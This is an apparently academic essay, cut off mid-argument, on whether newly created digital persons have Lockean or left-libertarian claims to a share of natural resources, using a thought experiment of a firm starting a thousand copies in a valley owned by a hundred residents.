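# The Lockean Proviso and the Claims of Newly Created Digital Persons to an Equal Share of Natural Resources

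## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Lockean proviso is the condition that anyone who takes part of nature as private property must leave "enough, and as good" for others. John Locke wrote the phrase in his *Second Treatise* (1689) with farmland and drinking water in mind, and philosophers still disagree about how much the proviso requires. The disagreement matters most for persons who arrive after others have taken everything. These latecomers could one day include digital persons, which are beings that run on computer hardware and have the moral standing of a person, whether they began as copies of human brains or as AIs of another design.

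Suppose a hundred people own all the land and water in a valley, along with its only sources of electricity, a gas field and a solar farm. A firm rents a building there, fills it with computers and starts a thousand digital persons. Each of them needs electricity to go on existing, and each needs a machine, which takes up space. Do the digital persons have a claim to any of the valley's resources? If so, is that claim against the residents or against the firm?

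The question doesn't depend on digital persons existing today. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person without feeling anything, provided it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. They do not think current AI agents meet that standard. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems with subjective experience, which is a slightly different matter. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 65% chance that one will exist by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably leans towards people who already take the idea seriously.

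A claim to a share of nature also differs from a right to own things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, sign contracts and sue, because the law would give them no protection by default. But in the valley, a right to hold property only lets the thousand keep what they manage to buy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) comes closer by suggesting, without endorsing the idea, that an AI person's right to continued existence may include access to energy. That would still be a claim based on need. The question in the Lockean tradition is whether persons have a claim on nature simply because nobody made it.

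### Locke's account

Locke starts from the premise that God gave the earth "to Mankind in common", which seems to rule out private property. Yet an apple feeds nobody until one particular person has it. If taking it required the consent of all mankind, Locke says, people would have starved despite the plenty. So he needs a way for one person to take something from the common stock without everyone's consent.

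In section 27 of the Second Treatise, Locke argues that each person has a property in his own person, and therefore in his own labour. When he works on something in its natural state, he mixes his labour with it and it becomes his. Nobody else then has a right to it, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". In section 33, Locke explains why the others have no complaint. A man who takes even a long drink from a river takes nothing from the next man, who still has a whole river of the same water. Locke says the same is true of land where there is enough of it.

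Read strictly, "at least where" means that labour is sufficient for ownership when enough and as good is left for others, and leaves open what happens when it is not. Most libertarians after Locke have nonetheless treated the clause as a requirement. Spafford (2023), in *When 'Enough and as Good' is Not Good Enough*, writes that it is popular among libertarians but that they still disagree about what counts as enough and as good.

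Locke accepted that population and money together had made land scarce in some places. He had separately held that nobody may take more than he can use before it spoils, but gold doesn't spoil, so with money, people could build up holdings far beyond their own use. He thought the world would still have enough land for twice its inhabitants if money had not led people to hold so much. Where land had become scarce, he appealed to consent, arguing that by agreeing to use money, people had tacitly agreed to unequal possession of the earth.

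That answer does not work well for the thousand, who had agreed to nothing before Monday. Locke gives a better one in section 37. Someone who fences ten acres and grows on them what a hundred wild acres would have yielded has in effect given ninety acres to mankind, so latecomers may find no free land but still enter a much richer world. This helps them only to the extent that they can get some of that wealth. Locke also says that people, once born, have a right to their preservation, and Vallentyne, in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*, notes that Locke recognised a duty to provide subsistence for those who cannot provide for themselves. Strict libertarians do not recognise that duty.

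### Self-ownership, natural resources and artifacts

Modern libertarians mostly drop Locke's theology but keep the structure of his argument. Its foundation is self-ownership, the right to control one's own body and mind as fully as one can control a thing one owns. Steiner and Vallentyne (2009), in *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, divide this into rights to control the use of oneself, to transfer those rights, to collect compensation for unauthorised use, to enforce all of these rights, and not to lose any of them without consent.

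Mazor and Vallentyne (2018) point out in *Libertarianism, left and right* that full self-ownership does not even guarantee a right to breathe, because the air is not part of anyone's person. It guarantees a digital person even less. A human being is at least born with her own body, but a digital person could own its mind completely and still have no right to run it on the firm's processors or the residents' electricity.

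Natural resources are things no person made, such as land, minerals, sunlight and space, valued in their unimproved state. Artifacts are things people made, including improvements to natural resources. The gas under the valley and the sunlight on the ridge are natural resources, while the well and the solar panels are artifacts. The firm's electricity depends on both, so a claim to natural resources covers only part of its value. Steiner and Vallentyne put beings with moral standing in neither class. This matters most for digital persons, because libertarians let people own the artifacts they make from their own materials, and the firm would own the thousand digital persons if they counted as artifacts.

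Appropriation is making an unowned thing one's private property. Not every Lockean thinks it requires labour. Vallentyne, in a debate in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), holds that the standard way to appropriate an area is to mark it off publicly and announce a claim to it. He also denies that owning oneself brings ownership of whatever one has worked on, and gives as a counterexample someone who secretly plants tomatoes on another person's land. On either account the thousand cannot appropriate any natural resources, because by the time they exist there is nothing unclaimed for them to work on or mark off.

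### How much an owner must leave

Some libertarians, among whom Mazor and Vallentyne place Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson, impose no proviso at all. They hold that whoever gets to an unowned thing first may keep it, whatever that leaves for others. The thousand would then have no claim against the residents. Steiner and Vallentyne find this position implausible because it implies that one person could appropriate the entire world and leave everybody else miserable without doing any injustice. Rothbard and Narveson argue that human activity accounts for the whole value of natural resources, so a first-comer takes nothing of value from anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the price people pay for a bare plot in a good location.

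Right-libertarians who do accept a proviso keep it weak. Robert Nozick, the best known of them, requires only that others end up no worse off than if the resources had stayed open to everyone's use, and an appropriator who would leave them worse off may compensate them for the difference. Whether an appropriation makes someone worse off then depends heavily on the baseline, the situation with which that person's position is compared. Steiner and Vallentyne describe another weak version, in which everyone must be left a decent share, enough perhaps to meet basic needs. They accept this as a minimum but deny that it is sufficient. Suppose nature could give everyone a wonderful life, and one person wrecks most of it but leaves everyone else just enough to get by. He has taken far more than his share, even though he has left the others decent shares.

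Left-libertarianism is the view that people own themselves and that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Its main argument is that no human being created natural resources, so nobody gets a better claim to them by arriving earlier. Left-libertarians disagree about what counts as egalitarian. Hillel Steiner would give each person a share of equal value, while Michael Otsuka would give more to people with worse prospects in life. On views like these, the thousand might have claims as large as the residents'.

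Eric Mack, a libertarian critic, thinks left-libertarians have not justified their premise that everyone has an equal right to the earth. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012), he responds to G. A. Cohen's complaint that Nozick blithely assumes the earth starts out unowned. Mack thinks it is not irresponsible to start without believing in a natural right to the earth and to leave the burden of proof with those who assert one. He adds that the equal rights left-libertarians propose tend either to conflict with self-ownership or to run into the problem of defining an equal share of the earth. The conflict with self-ownership is easier to avoid, but measuring equal shares is a real problem, and it gets worse when some claimants want farmland and others want only electricity.

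### What is owned and what belongs to all

The clash arises if "given in common" means that everyone jointly owns the earth. In his contribution to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters*, Mack distinguishes this reading, which requires everyone's agreement for any private appropriation, from one that gives each person a distinct equal share from the start. He notes that Locke rejects both. Joint ownership would leave self-owners unable to do anything without everyone's permission, since every action uses some land or air. With several generations, getting that permission is impossible even in principle, because nobody can get the consent of people born after they die.

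Steiner and Vallentyne avoid this by distinguishing two ways something can belong to a person, which ordinary speech treats as one. If I own something, you need my consent to use it, which lawyers call protection by a property rule. If it belongs to me in a weaker way, you may use it without my consent but must compensate me, which lawyers call protection by a liability rule. On their view, natural resources start out unowned and belong to everyone in this weaker way. Anyone may take them without asking, but anyone who takes more than a fair share must pay those left with less.

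The residents of the valley therefore did nothing wrong by drilling before the thousand existed, and the thousand cannot now shut the well, though they may be owed compensation. This removes at least the crude form of the conflict with self-ownership, because nobody needs permission to act. It also works for newcomers, who can be paid today for something that happened a century ago, even though it is too late for them to refuse consent.

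### Why late arrival is the hard case

Vallentyne imagines two people, alone in the world, who divide its natural resources fairly. Ten years later two more people come into existence, through no choice of the first two. Vallentyne thinks it implausible that the old division is still fair just because it was fair when they made it, and concludes that owners must keep meeting the proviso for as long as they own the resources.

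The conclusion makes owners less secure in their possessions, because their fair share shrinks whenever somebody new appears. Vallentyne himself thinks people need such security to make plans, and so rejects a regime in which others may help themselves to the apples one has gathered. Widerquist's complaint in *The Problem of Property*, made on behalf of people without property, counts on the other side. They have to work for owners to survive, and owners ask them to respect property while they have none for the owners to respect in return.

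Libertarian theory often sets the problem aside. Mazor and Vallentyne assume a single generation of adults for most of their survey and list future people among the questions for later research. The problem remains even if people who do not exist yet have no rights, because on Monday the thousand do exist and the residents still hold everything. Steiner and Vallentyne point out that newcomers whose lives overlap with those of earlier owners have rights against those owners, even on theories that give future people none.

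Digital persons make all this harder, first because their numbers could grow so quickly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of one lifetime. If the valley recalculated equal shares on Monday, each resident's share would fall from 1/100 to 1/1,100 by noon. The number of residents is also open to dispute, since Shulman and Bostrom are unsure whether an exact copy is a new person.

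The thousand digital persons exist because a firm decided to start them, whereas Vallentyne's newcomers appear through nobody's choice. Caviola and Saad's respondents widely expected companies to be the main producers of digital minds, although they split on whether the first ones would be deliberate creations or by-products. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, worry that firms and states may lack the sympathies that usually restrain parents. If the firm keeps the profit from its digital persons while the residents provide those persons' shares of resources, it also has an incentive to start more.

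Lifespan matters because death is one way that resources return to the common pool. On Steiner and Vallentyne's account, the dead have no rights, and whatever they still owned goes back to the pool. A digital person need not age, and might never return anything. It might also live very briefly, since Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. Turnover would then strain the pool, because each replacement would have a new claim.

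This matters mainly because humans could have to share resources they need. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that digital persons could live on computing power and energy instead of food and shelter, but that these still draw on our shared base of resources. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have stronger claims to natural resources than humans do on most reasonable moral views, not only on utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total well-being. That would reduce what humans could defensibly claim.

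What the thousand can claim depends first on who has a claim at all, and whether a thousand copies count as a thousand claimants. The next step is to choose between Nozick's comparison, Steiner's equal shares and Otsuka's larger shares for people with worse prospects. Applying the chosen rule requires separating the value of land and sunlight, which is to be divided, from the value of what people have built with them. Other questions are whether shares stay fixed or change as new persons arrive, and whether the firm or the residents must provide for the arrivals. One can then use population figures to calculate how much would remain for the humans. The last step, before anyone adopts the rule, is to look for ways in which a firm, or a digital person able to copy itself, could exploit it.

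## Who has a claim, and how copies are counted

So far we have assumed that the thousand digital persons in the valley are persons. The residents could fairly ask why anything running in the firm's building should have rights at all. If the firm made all thousand by copying one mind, they could also ask why the copies should have a thousand claims instead of one.

### What it takes to have rights

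Steiner and Vallentyne describe two long-standing views of what rights are for. On the choice-protecting theory, rights protect the capacity to make choices, so only beings capable of fairly sophisticated choices have them. This excludes young children and lower animals. On the interest-protecting theory, rights protect interests, so children and many animals can have them.

Libertarians have always preferred the choice-protecting theory of rights. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, defines a right-holder as whoever has the power to waive or enforce the other party's duty. He rejects the interest-protecting theory because it would let others exercise a person's rights for his own good. Forcibly stopping someone from smoking could then be compatible with his rights, or even required by them, which few libertarians can accept.

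Vallentyne favours a hybrid, the choice-prioritizing theory. If I have a right against your doing something to me, you wrong me if you do it after I have validly refused, or if it is against my interests and I have not validly consented. So someone who pushes me out of the path of a truck I haven't seen doesn't violate my rights, even though I never consented. In *Answers to Five Questions on Normative Ethics* (2007), Vallentyne adds that for a being that feels but has no autonomy, the hybrid works just like the interest-protecting theory.

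Which digital minds can have rights depends on the theory. An agent that reasons and plans but feels nothing can have full rights on the choice-protecting theory. It probably has none on the interest-protecting theory, since most versions count only the interests of beings that can feel. The hybrid theory gives an odd result. The agent's refusal would seem to count, but because it has no interests, it can't be wronged by anything it hasn't refused. If the firm deleted it during a pause, before it had heard of the plan, the firm would violate no right. A simpler digital mind that suffers but cannot plan has no rights on the choice-protecting theory but can have them on the other two.

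On Sunday, the day before the firm starts the thousand digital persons, they do not exist. On the choice-protecting theory, they therefore have no rights yet, and the residents could burn all the gas that night without wronging them. On the other two theories, people who will definitely exist can already have rights, because present actions can affect their interests. Steiner and Vallentyne admit that the choice-protecting answer is uncomfortable. If I set a bomb today that will certainly kill someone who comes into existence tomorrow, I seem to wrong her, even though she had no rights when I set it. A firm could do the same to a digital person by writing a deletion timer into the person's code before starting it.

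None of this gives a possible person a right to exist. Vallentyne tentatively holds, in a view he calls "very foggy", that an individual has moral standing relative to an action if that individual would have some potential for well-being if someone performed the action. On this view, the firm wrongs nobody by never starting the thousand digital persons, but if it does start them, their well-being counts from the outset.

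### Whether it matters what they are made of

These theories do not mention biology, and Bostrom and Shulman propose two principles that explicitly rule it out as a basis for differences in moral status. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience and differ only in what they run on. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination applies the same rule to two beings that differ only in how they came into existence. If both principles are right, the residents cannot dismiss the thousand for being made of silicon or for coming out of a factory.

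Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. Mary Anne Warren thinks relationships can raise a being's status, which is why babies and pets count for more than their own capacities would warrant. Shelly Kagan thinks a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because the process that produced that human could easily have produced one with typical abilities. Neither exception helps the residents much, because both raise the status of beings with limited capacities without lowering the status of a being who already has the capacities of a person.

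A more important limit is that the principles compare only beings with the same conscious experience, so they don't apply to a machine that does everything a human does but feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think such a machine could still be a person. They take their two requirements for personhood, a sense of justice and a conception of a good life, from John Rawls, who called them the two "moral powers" and used them to define a person for political purposes. Rawls wanted a definition that citizens with very different religions and philosophies could all accept, so he left out contested claims about minds and souls. Whether a machine can feel is equally contested, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that requiring feeling would defeat the definition's purpose.

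They do require persistence. A language model run that lasted a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but they doubt that it could be a person, because persons exercise the two powers over a whole life. They also stop short of giving artificial persons the same rights as humans. They tentatively hold that artificial persons would have valid claims, but that these would differ from human claims because artificial persons would persist differently and have different reasons to cooperate. On this view, the thousand would all be claimants, but it would not follow that each is owed as much as a resident.

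A resident who takes Locke literally could also reply that God gave the earth to mankind, which does not include software. Locke's own case for natural equality, in section 4 of the *Second Treatise*, appeals both to belonging to the same species and to having the same faculties, and a digital person would meet only the second condition. Modern left-libertarians argue instead that no human made natural resources, but this does not explain why only humans should have equal claims to them. The residents might say that humanity inherited the earth from earlier humans, but an argument from inheritance would also give landowners' children a stronger claim than other children, which is what left-libertarians set out to deny.

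Others would prevent the problem from arising. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, opposes legal personhood for AI systems in its Pro-Human AI Declaration. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* reports that the declaration also says AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". That clause would be pointless if no system could deserve personhood. It may be a good reason not to start the thousand copies, but it doesn't settle their claims once they are running. The post also points out that sentience might emerge in a system without anyone designing it.

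In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can separate, rather than as a fact to be discovered. Maritime law, for example, lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because shipowners are often out of reach, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. A society could likewise make AI agents answerable in court without giving them votes, or presumably any of the gas. This is a serious challenge to Lockeans, who think people have claims on nature before any society confers them. But the residents cannot use it only against digital persons, because if societies create all such claims, the residents had no prior claim to the valley either.

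### Why the firm might own what it made

Even if the thousand qualify as persons, the firm can argue that they are artifacts its engineers made from chips and code it had bought, and therefore its property. But the same argument applies to human beings. Susan Moller Okin raised it against Nozick in 1989, and *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory* (Andersson 2007) examines it in detail. If a woman owns herself, she owns her labour and what she produces with it. If someone gives or sells her sperm, she can produce a baby using only her own body and its nourishment, so she owns the baby. Since everybody was once a baby, it is hard to see how anyone comes to own himself.

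Andersson doesn't think this is a contradiction, because Nozick could say that only beings able to shape their lives by an overall plan own themselves. Mothers would then own infants but not adults. But she thinks Okin could have made a stronger argument. If both parents produce a child and own it from conception, it is unclear why their ownership should end when the child grows up, since a farmer still owns a calf after it becomes a cow. The theory would remain consistent but might apply to no one, because there might be no self-owners left, a result Andersson calls morally repugnant.

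Sir Robert Filmer, the royalist whom Locke was answering, accepted something close to that. On Steiner's account, Filmer held that God made the human species and transferred it to Adam, whose title passed down to a single living person, the rightful absolute monarch and only self-owner. Locke replied that parents do not own their children because they neither understand nor control the whole process that produces them. Andersson objects that this would also stop farmers from owning crops and cattle. Applied to software, it would have the strange result that a programmer would own a digital mind if they understood every line of it, but not if they had trained a neural network without understanding the result.

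Steiner's own solution starts from the observation that nothing can be made from nothing. Parents make a child partly from germ-line genetic information, which passes from one generation to the next through eggs and sperm. This information came from creatures that were neither persons nor anyone's products, so Steiner classes it as a natural resource. Whatever rule governs natural resources can therefore restrict parents' rights over a child. One restriction Steiner suggests is that these rights expire when the child becomes a moral agent.

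He prefers this to declaring that everyone owns himself. If the labour of bearing and raising a child gives the parents no claim to the child at all, he argues, others can say that labour gives no claim to anything else. He also wants to explain why he, and not his three-year-old son, should pay when the boy damages someone's property.

A digital person has no eggs or sperm in its history, unless it began as a scan of a human brain. The scanned brain developed partly from inherited genes, so Steiner's argument might apply indirectly. Steiner notes that synthesised genetic information calls for an adapted argument, which he developed in 1999. He also observes that human labour accounts for more of a breeder's herd than of a herd whose owner does no breeding. By the same reasoning, human labour would account for nearly all of a designed mind.

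Widening the argument from genes to all natural resources would show only that the firm owes something for its materials. Its chips contain silicon and copper, and its electricity comes from gas and sunlight, so no digital mind is purely a product of labour. But under Steiner's usual rule, people who hold natural resources must pay their value into a common fund, and a firm that has paid for its silicon keeps its chips. The rule gives no grounds for taking the finished product from a maker who has paid. To free the thousand, Steiner needs the further condition that a maker's title expires when the product can choose for itself. That condition is justified by what the product has become, and it would be just as plausible if every ingredient had been artificial. Children's freedom depends on the same condition, since Steiner would tax parents on the value of the genes they use. His appeal to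 genetic information therefore supports his conclusion less than it seems to, even for humans.

Woollard (2017), in *I, Me, Mine*, gives a better answer, which does not depend on genes. She points out that the problem arises even without self-ownership. In one of her cases, scientists use materials from a privately owned laboratory to build a sentient, self-conscious robot with its own idea of how it would like to live. If people always own whatever their property produces, the scientists own the robot's body, even if nobody owns himself. Woollard concludes that this principle needs an exception. Makers have a real title to what they make, but it is defeasible, meaning that a stronger title can override it. A person's title to her own body is stronger than any maker's, because she acts on the world through that body, the world acts on her mainly through it, and what happens to it largely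 determines how her life goes.

This keeps what Steiner wanted, because labour still gives a title unless a person's title to her own body defeats it. But strict libertarians would have to give up full self-ownership. Woollard defends a weaker kind of ownership, which she says is compatible with redistributive taxation and legal duties to help others.

Her answer works best for the robot, which has its own body. It is less clear what counts as the body of a digital person that shares a rented server with hundreds of others and might be on a different one tomorrow. Bostrom and Shulman think moving from one computer to another can preserve everything a digital mind has reason to care about in survival. If so, a digital person's relation to any particular processor is more like a tenant's relation to a flat than a human's relation to their hands. The digital person depends on the processor,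 but Woollard denies that needing a thing is enough to make someone its owner. The most natural reading is that a digital person owns its mind, including the stored state that makes it who it is, while the firm still owns the server.

That would leave the firm free to switch it off. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka address a similar problem for humans in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*. If someone owned the whole world apart from one woman and refused to let her be anywhere in it, she would be trespassing wherever she stood and would lose some of her rights. Their careful definition of full self-ownership therefore includes permission to occupy the space one is in. If that permission covers memory in someone else's server, the firm may not evict the thousand, but if it covers only natural space, they need a claim to resources of their own.

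Self-ownership alone does not provide a claim to an equal share of natural resources, and Vallentyne and colleagues treat equal claims to nature as an independent principle. But they hold that all agents own themselves, and limiting these equal claims to humans would require a separate argument.

### Whether a thousand copies have a thousand claims

Suppose the firm made a thousand digital persons by copying one mind exactly. After they have all run for a day, it pauses five hundred of them. Under an equal division, the share of the valley's natural resources that its hundred residents keep depends almost entirely on how we count the copies.

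| What counts as one share | Digital shares | Left for the 100 residents together |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy, running or paused | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Each running copy | 500 | 16.7% |
| Each lineage (all copies of one original) | 1 | 99.0% |
| Each subjective year lived per calendar year, with running copies at ten times human speed | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| Moral status, each copy at a tenth of a human's | 100 | 50.0% |
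| Moral status, each copy at ten times a human's | 10,000 | 1.0% |

Counting by lineage is by far the best result for the residents. It would be correct if a copy were merely more of the same person, as it may be at the instant of copying, but it becomes less plausible as the copies have different experiences and form different plans. Human identical twins begin as one embryo, and nobody thinks they should split a single share. Steiner and Vallentyne also reject group shares in a related case, where a generation of ten people precedes a generation of twenty. The philosopher Axel Gosseries had tentatively suggested giving each generation half of what nature provides, but Steiner and Vallentyne think justice holds between individuals, so each person may use a thirtieth.

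The choice-protecting theory suggests that copies become separate individuals once one could consent to something while another refused. Two copies that receive exactly the same inputs and run in lockstep could not do this, so they might count as one chooser running twice. Once their inputs differ, each can waive or enforce duties for itself. The interest-protecting theory may separate them sooner. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, even if the experiences are identical. But their claim is about the quantity of experience, which can increase without adding people, as when one human lives twice as long as her neighbour.

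Copies can count as separate individuals and still hold some things jointly. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might have collective rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a shared reputation. They compare this with holding a person responsible for what their earlier self did. A thousand copies could therefore hold the original's patents jointly and still have separate claims to natural resources.

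The five hundred paused copies make no choices and have no experiences, but the same is true of people under anaesthetic, who keep their shares. Bostrom and Shulman compare restarting an emulated human to waking from a coma, which suggests that a paused person still has a claim as long as somebody can restart it. If paused copies weren't counted, the firm would also raise each resident's share from 1/1,100 to 1/600 by pausing five hundred people, which would give residents a reason to want the other copies paused too.

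A backup file that has never run is different, because nobody has yet lived as that copy. Andersson's answer to Okin would make this distinction harder to defend. She argues that fetuses and infants own themselves because they are potential moral subjects, and a stored file looks at least as close to becoming one as an embryo does. If potential were enough, every backup on the firm's disks would be a claimant, and an afternoon of routine copying could create more claimants than the valley has residents. It seems better to start counting when a copy first runs. Given Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's doubts about momentary persons, one might also require that it run for more than a few minutes.

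Subjective time is a poor unit for counting shares if, as Steiner and Vallentyne say, the right to an equal share is a right to an initial share. Someone who starts with 30 units and uses up 20 cannot then demand half of whatever is left. Digital minds can run at different speeds, and Bostrom and Shulman take subjective time to be proportional to the speed of computation, so a copy running ten times faster than a human lives ten years in one. A share for each year lived would turn the starting endowment into a continuing income, and would give more to a human who reached ninety than to one who died at fifty. It would also let whoever controls the clock speed decide how much everyone else gets. A fast mind uses more electricity, but that affects its share only on theories that compensate people for an expensive life.

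Weighting shares by moral status has a stronger basis in the literature, because egalitarians already have trouble with animals. Vallentyne set out the problem in *Of Mice and Men* (2005). If justice requires equal well-being and mice are included, a typical mouse has a far stronger claim to resources than almost any human, since its life contains so much less well-being. People would have to give mice enormous amounts of resources, which Vallentyne calls the Problematic Conclusion. Dividing resources equally, rather than aiming at equal well-being, avoids that argument, but one share per mouse would still leave humans with very little because there are so many mice. The choice-protecting theory excludes both mice and young children.

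Kagan's solution, in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), is a hierarchy of moral status in which the interests of beings with higher status count for more. Crummett argues that this has counterintuitive consequences of its own, in both real and hypothetical cases. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review essay on Kagan's book, rejects his premises that moral standing ultimately comes from agency and that counting everyone's interests equally would demand too much of us.

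Relying on a hierarchy is dangerous for the residents. It protects them from the claims of mice only by entitling higher beings to more, and Bostrom and Shulman think some digital minds, which they call "super-patients", could have a higher moral status than humans. The last two rows of the table use the same rule, but the residents' share is half in one and a hundredth in the other because the copies rank differently. A threshold would serve the residents better. Rawls counts citizens as equals if they have the two moral powers to a required minimum, and having more of either doesn't entitle them to anything extra. Giving one share to everyone above the minimum would exclude mice and give super-patients no more than anybody else. This rule alone doesn't settle how to treat infants, though a libertarian could hold their shares for them until they grow up.

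In practice, a share also has to go to somebody. Leibo and colleagues say a person must be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. Humans are addressable through their bodies and identity papers, and companies through their registered offices. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could register with a trusted authority or use cryptographic addresses. Registration cannot show how many persons there are, since one mind could hold ten addresses, but without it nobody could check that the thousand shares went to a thousand different recipients.

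Of these ways of counting, one share for each separate person, running or paused, fits the Lockean argument best. It is also hard on the residents, who together get 9.1% of the valley's natural resources. Letting one mind multiply its claims by copying itself would invite abuse, but the copies would still be persons.

### When nobody knows whether they are persons

All of this assumes that people in the valley know whether the AI systems they are dealing with are persons. Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, considers systems that might be persons and might be ordinary machines. He thinks it is best not to create them, because every way of treating them is bad. Giving them no rights would be equivalent to slavery and murder if they were persons, while giving them full rights could mean letting humans die for the sake of machines that feel nothing. Protecting them about as well as we protect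 dogs would demand little of humans, but would still amount to slavery if they were persons.

Another option is to weight rights by the probability that a being deserves them. Schwitzgebel imagines Billy, an AI system with a 15% chance of deserving full rights. Billy would get 15% of a vote, and a rescuer would save one human rather than six Billies, but seven Billies rather than one human. Billy might also pay an 85% tax on his income. Schwitzgebel objects that nobody could justify the percentages precisely and that partial rights would be full of loopholes. If the penalty for cheating Billy were only 15% of the usual one, cheating him could easily be profitable.

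A share of natural resources is easier to scale than most rights because one can grant any fraction of it. But two ways of calculating the copies' share give very different answers. Suppose each of the thousand copies has a 15% chance of being a person. If each counts as 15% of a claimant, the copies have 150 shares against the residents' 100, and so get 60% of the total. The other method averages the two possible divisions, weighted by their probability. There is a 15% chance that the copies are owed 91% of the resources and an 85% chance that they are owed nothing, so they get about 14%.

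Counting each copy as 15% of a claimant makes sense if the uncertainty is separate for each one, so that about 150 of the thousand are probably persons and nobody can tell which. But either all exact copies are persons or none are, so weighting the two divisions fits the case better. It also limits what the residents can lose while the doubt lasts. However many copies the firm made, their combined share could never exceed 15% of the valley, whereas under the other method it would approach the whole valley as the number of copies grew.

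Schwitzgebel's basic objection still applies, since if the copies are persons, they would get less than a sixth of what they are owed. He thinks a more workable compromise would be "patchy" rights, with full rights in some areas of life and none in others. He finds it hard to decide which group property belongs in. A being that can own nothing depends entirely on other people's goodwill, which could become slavery in practice, while unlimited property could give AI systems enormous power. He suggests capping their income and wealth at a generously middle-class level.

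Another advantage of payments over votes and rescues is that they can come late. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once it is safer to do so. The valley could similarly set aside the money for disputed shares until more is known about what the copies are. The five hundred paused copies could wait for years without noticing, but the running ones would need electricity in the meantime.

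## Nozick's test for a person who arrives late

Suppose the residents accept that the thousand are persons and that each copy counts as one. The residents still own all the land, gas and sunlight in the valley, and the thousand own nothing. Nozick's proviso is a good rule to try first because it requires little of owners. The thousand can make any claim it supports without assuming that everyone has an equal right to the earth.

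### How one latecomer could undo every title

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick doubts the common claim that there was once enough and as good left for others, as a strict reading of Locke's proviso requires, but that now there isn't. Suppose Z is the first person who finds nothing left to appropriate. Y, who took the last piece, made Z worse off by removing her chance to take something, so Y broke the proviso. But then X, who took the piece before that, left Y with nothing he could permissibly take, which made Y worse off, so X broke it too. The same reasoning applies to W, and so on back to A, the first person to appropriate land. If the argument works, the arrival of the thousand on Monday shows that the residents never had permanent titles to the valley.

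Nozick blocks the argument by separating two losses. Z has lost the chance to improve her position by appropriating something. She may also have lost the free use of things she once used without owning. A stringent proviso protects people against both losses, and a weaker one protects only free use. Under the weaker one, Y did nothing wrong as long as Z can still gather food and graze animals on what remains, so the argument cannot go on to fault those who appropriated before Y.

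Cohen, in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), points out that this isn't enough for Nozick's purposes. In the kind of capitalist society Nozick defends, private owners hold all the land, so people without property have nothing left to use freely. If the weaker proviso were the only test, that society would fail it. Cohen argues that the owners' holdings can still be justified because Nozick also lets them compensate people for what they lose. The valley's residents have also left nothing open, so they have to show that the thousand are no worse off overall.

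Nozick thinks the benefits of private property already mostly provide this compensation. Private property tends to put resources in the hands of people who use them productively, and it lets people try new ideas without first persuading a committee. It also gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* stresses that each individual must end up no worse off. The argument is therefore not utilitarian, since a large gain for society doesn't excuse a loss to one person.

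### The water hole and the drug

Most of Nozick's examples concern things people die without. The owner of an island may not order a castaway back into the sea, and nobody may appropriate the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The limit on charging also applies to someone who owned one of several water holes, if the others dry up through no fault of his. His original claim was good, so the proviso must continue to restrict property after somebody acquires it. Nozick says that every title carries the proviso's "historical shadow". The proviso also restricts purchases, since a person who may not appropriate all the drinkable water may not appropriate some of it and buy the rest.

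By contrast, Nozick allows a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals to refuse to sell it except on his own terms, even to people who will die without it, because he has not made the chemicals scarce and anyone else could have used them. Nozick also describes a case in between, where someone finds a natural cure in a remote place and takes all of it. At first he deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that others would have found it, and Nozick suggests that this might limit the finder's rights, such as his right to bequeath the supply. He would put a time limit on patents for the same reason.

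So the thousand can't claim something merely because they need it to stay alive. The gas and the sunlight resemble the water hole, but the firm's processors resemble the drug, at least if the firm made them from ordinary materials. In that case the firm may charge what it likes for them, even though no copy can run without one. Its patents should expire around the time somebody else would have invented the same chip.

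The castaway seems a closer match for a digital person whom the firm wants to switch off. But if nobody had owned the island, it would still have been there for the castaway, whereas the server would not have existed without an owner.

### Comparing a copy with its baseline

Suppose a copy earns $12 a day translating documents. It pays $10 a day for its machine and electricity, including $3 that the residents charge for the gas itself, and keeps $2. To apply Nozick's test, we have to choose a baseline, work out what the copy would have had under that baseline, and compare that with what it has now.

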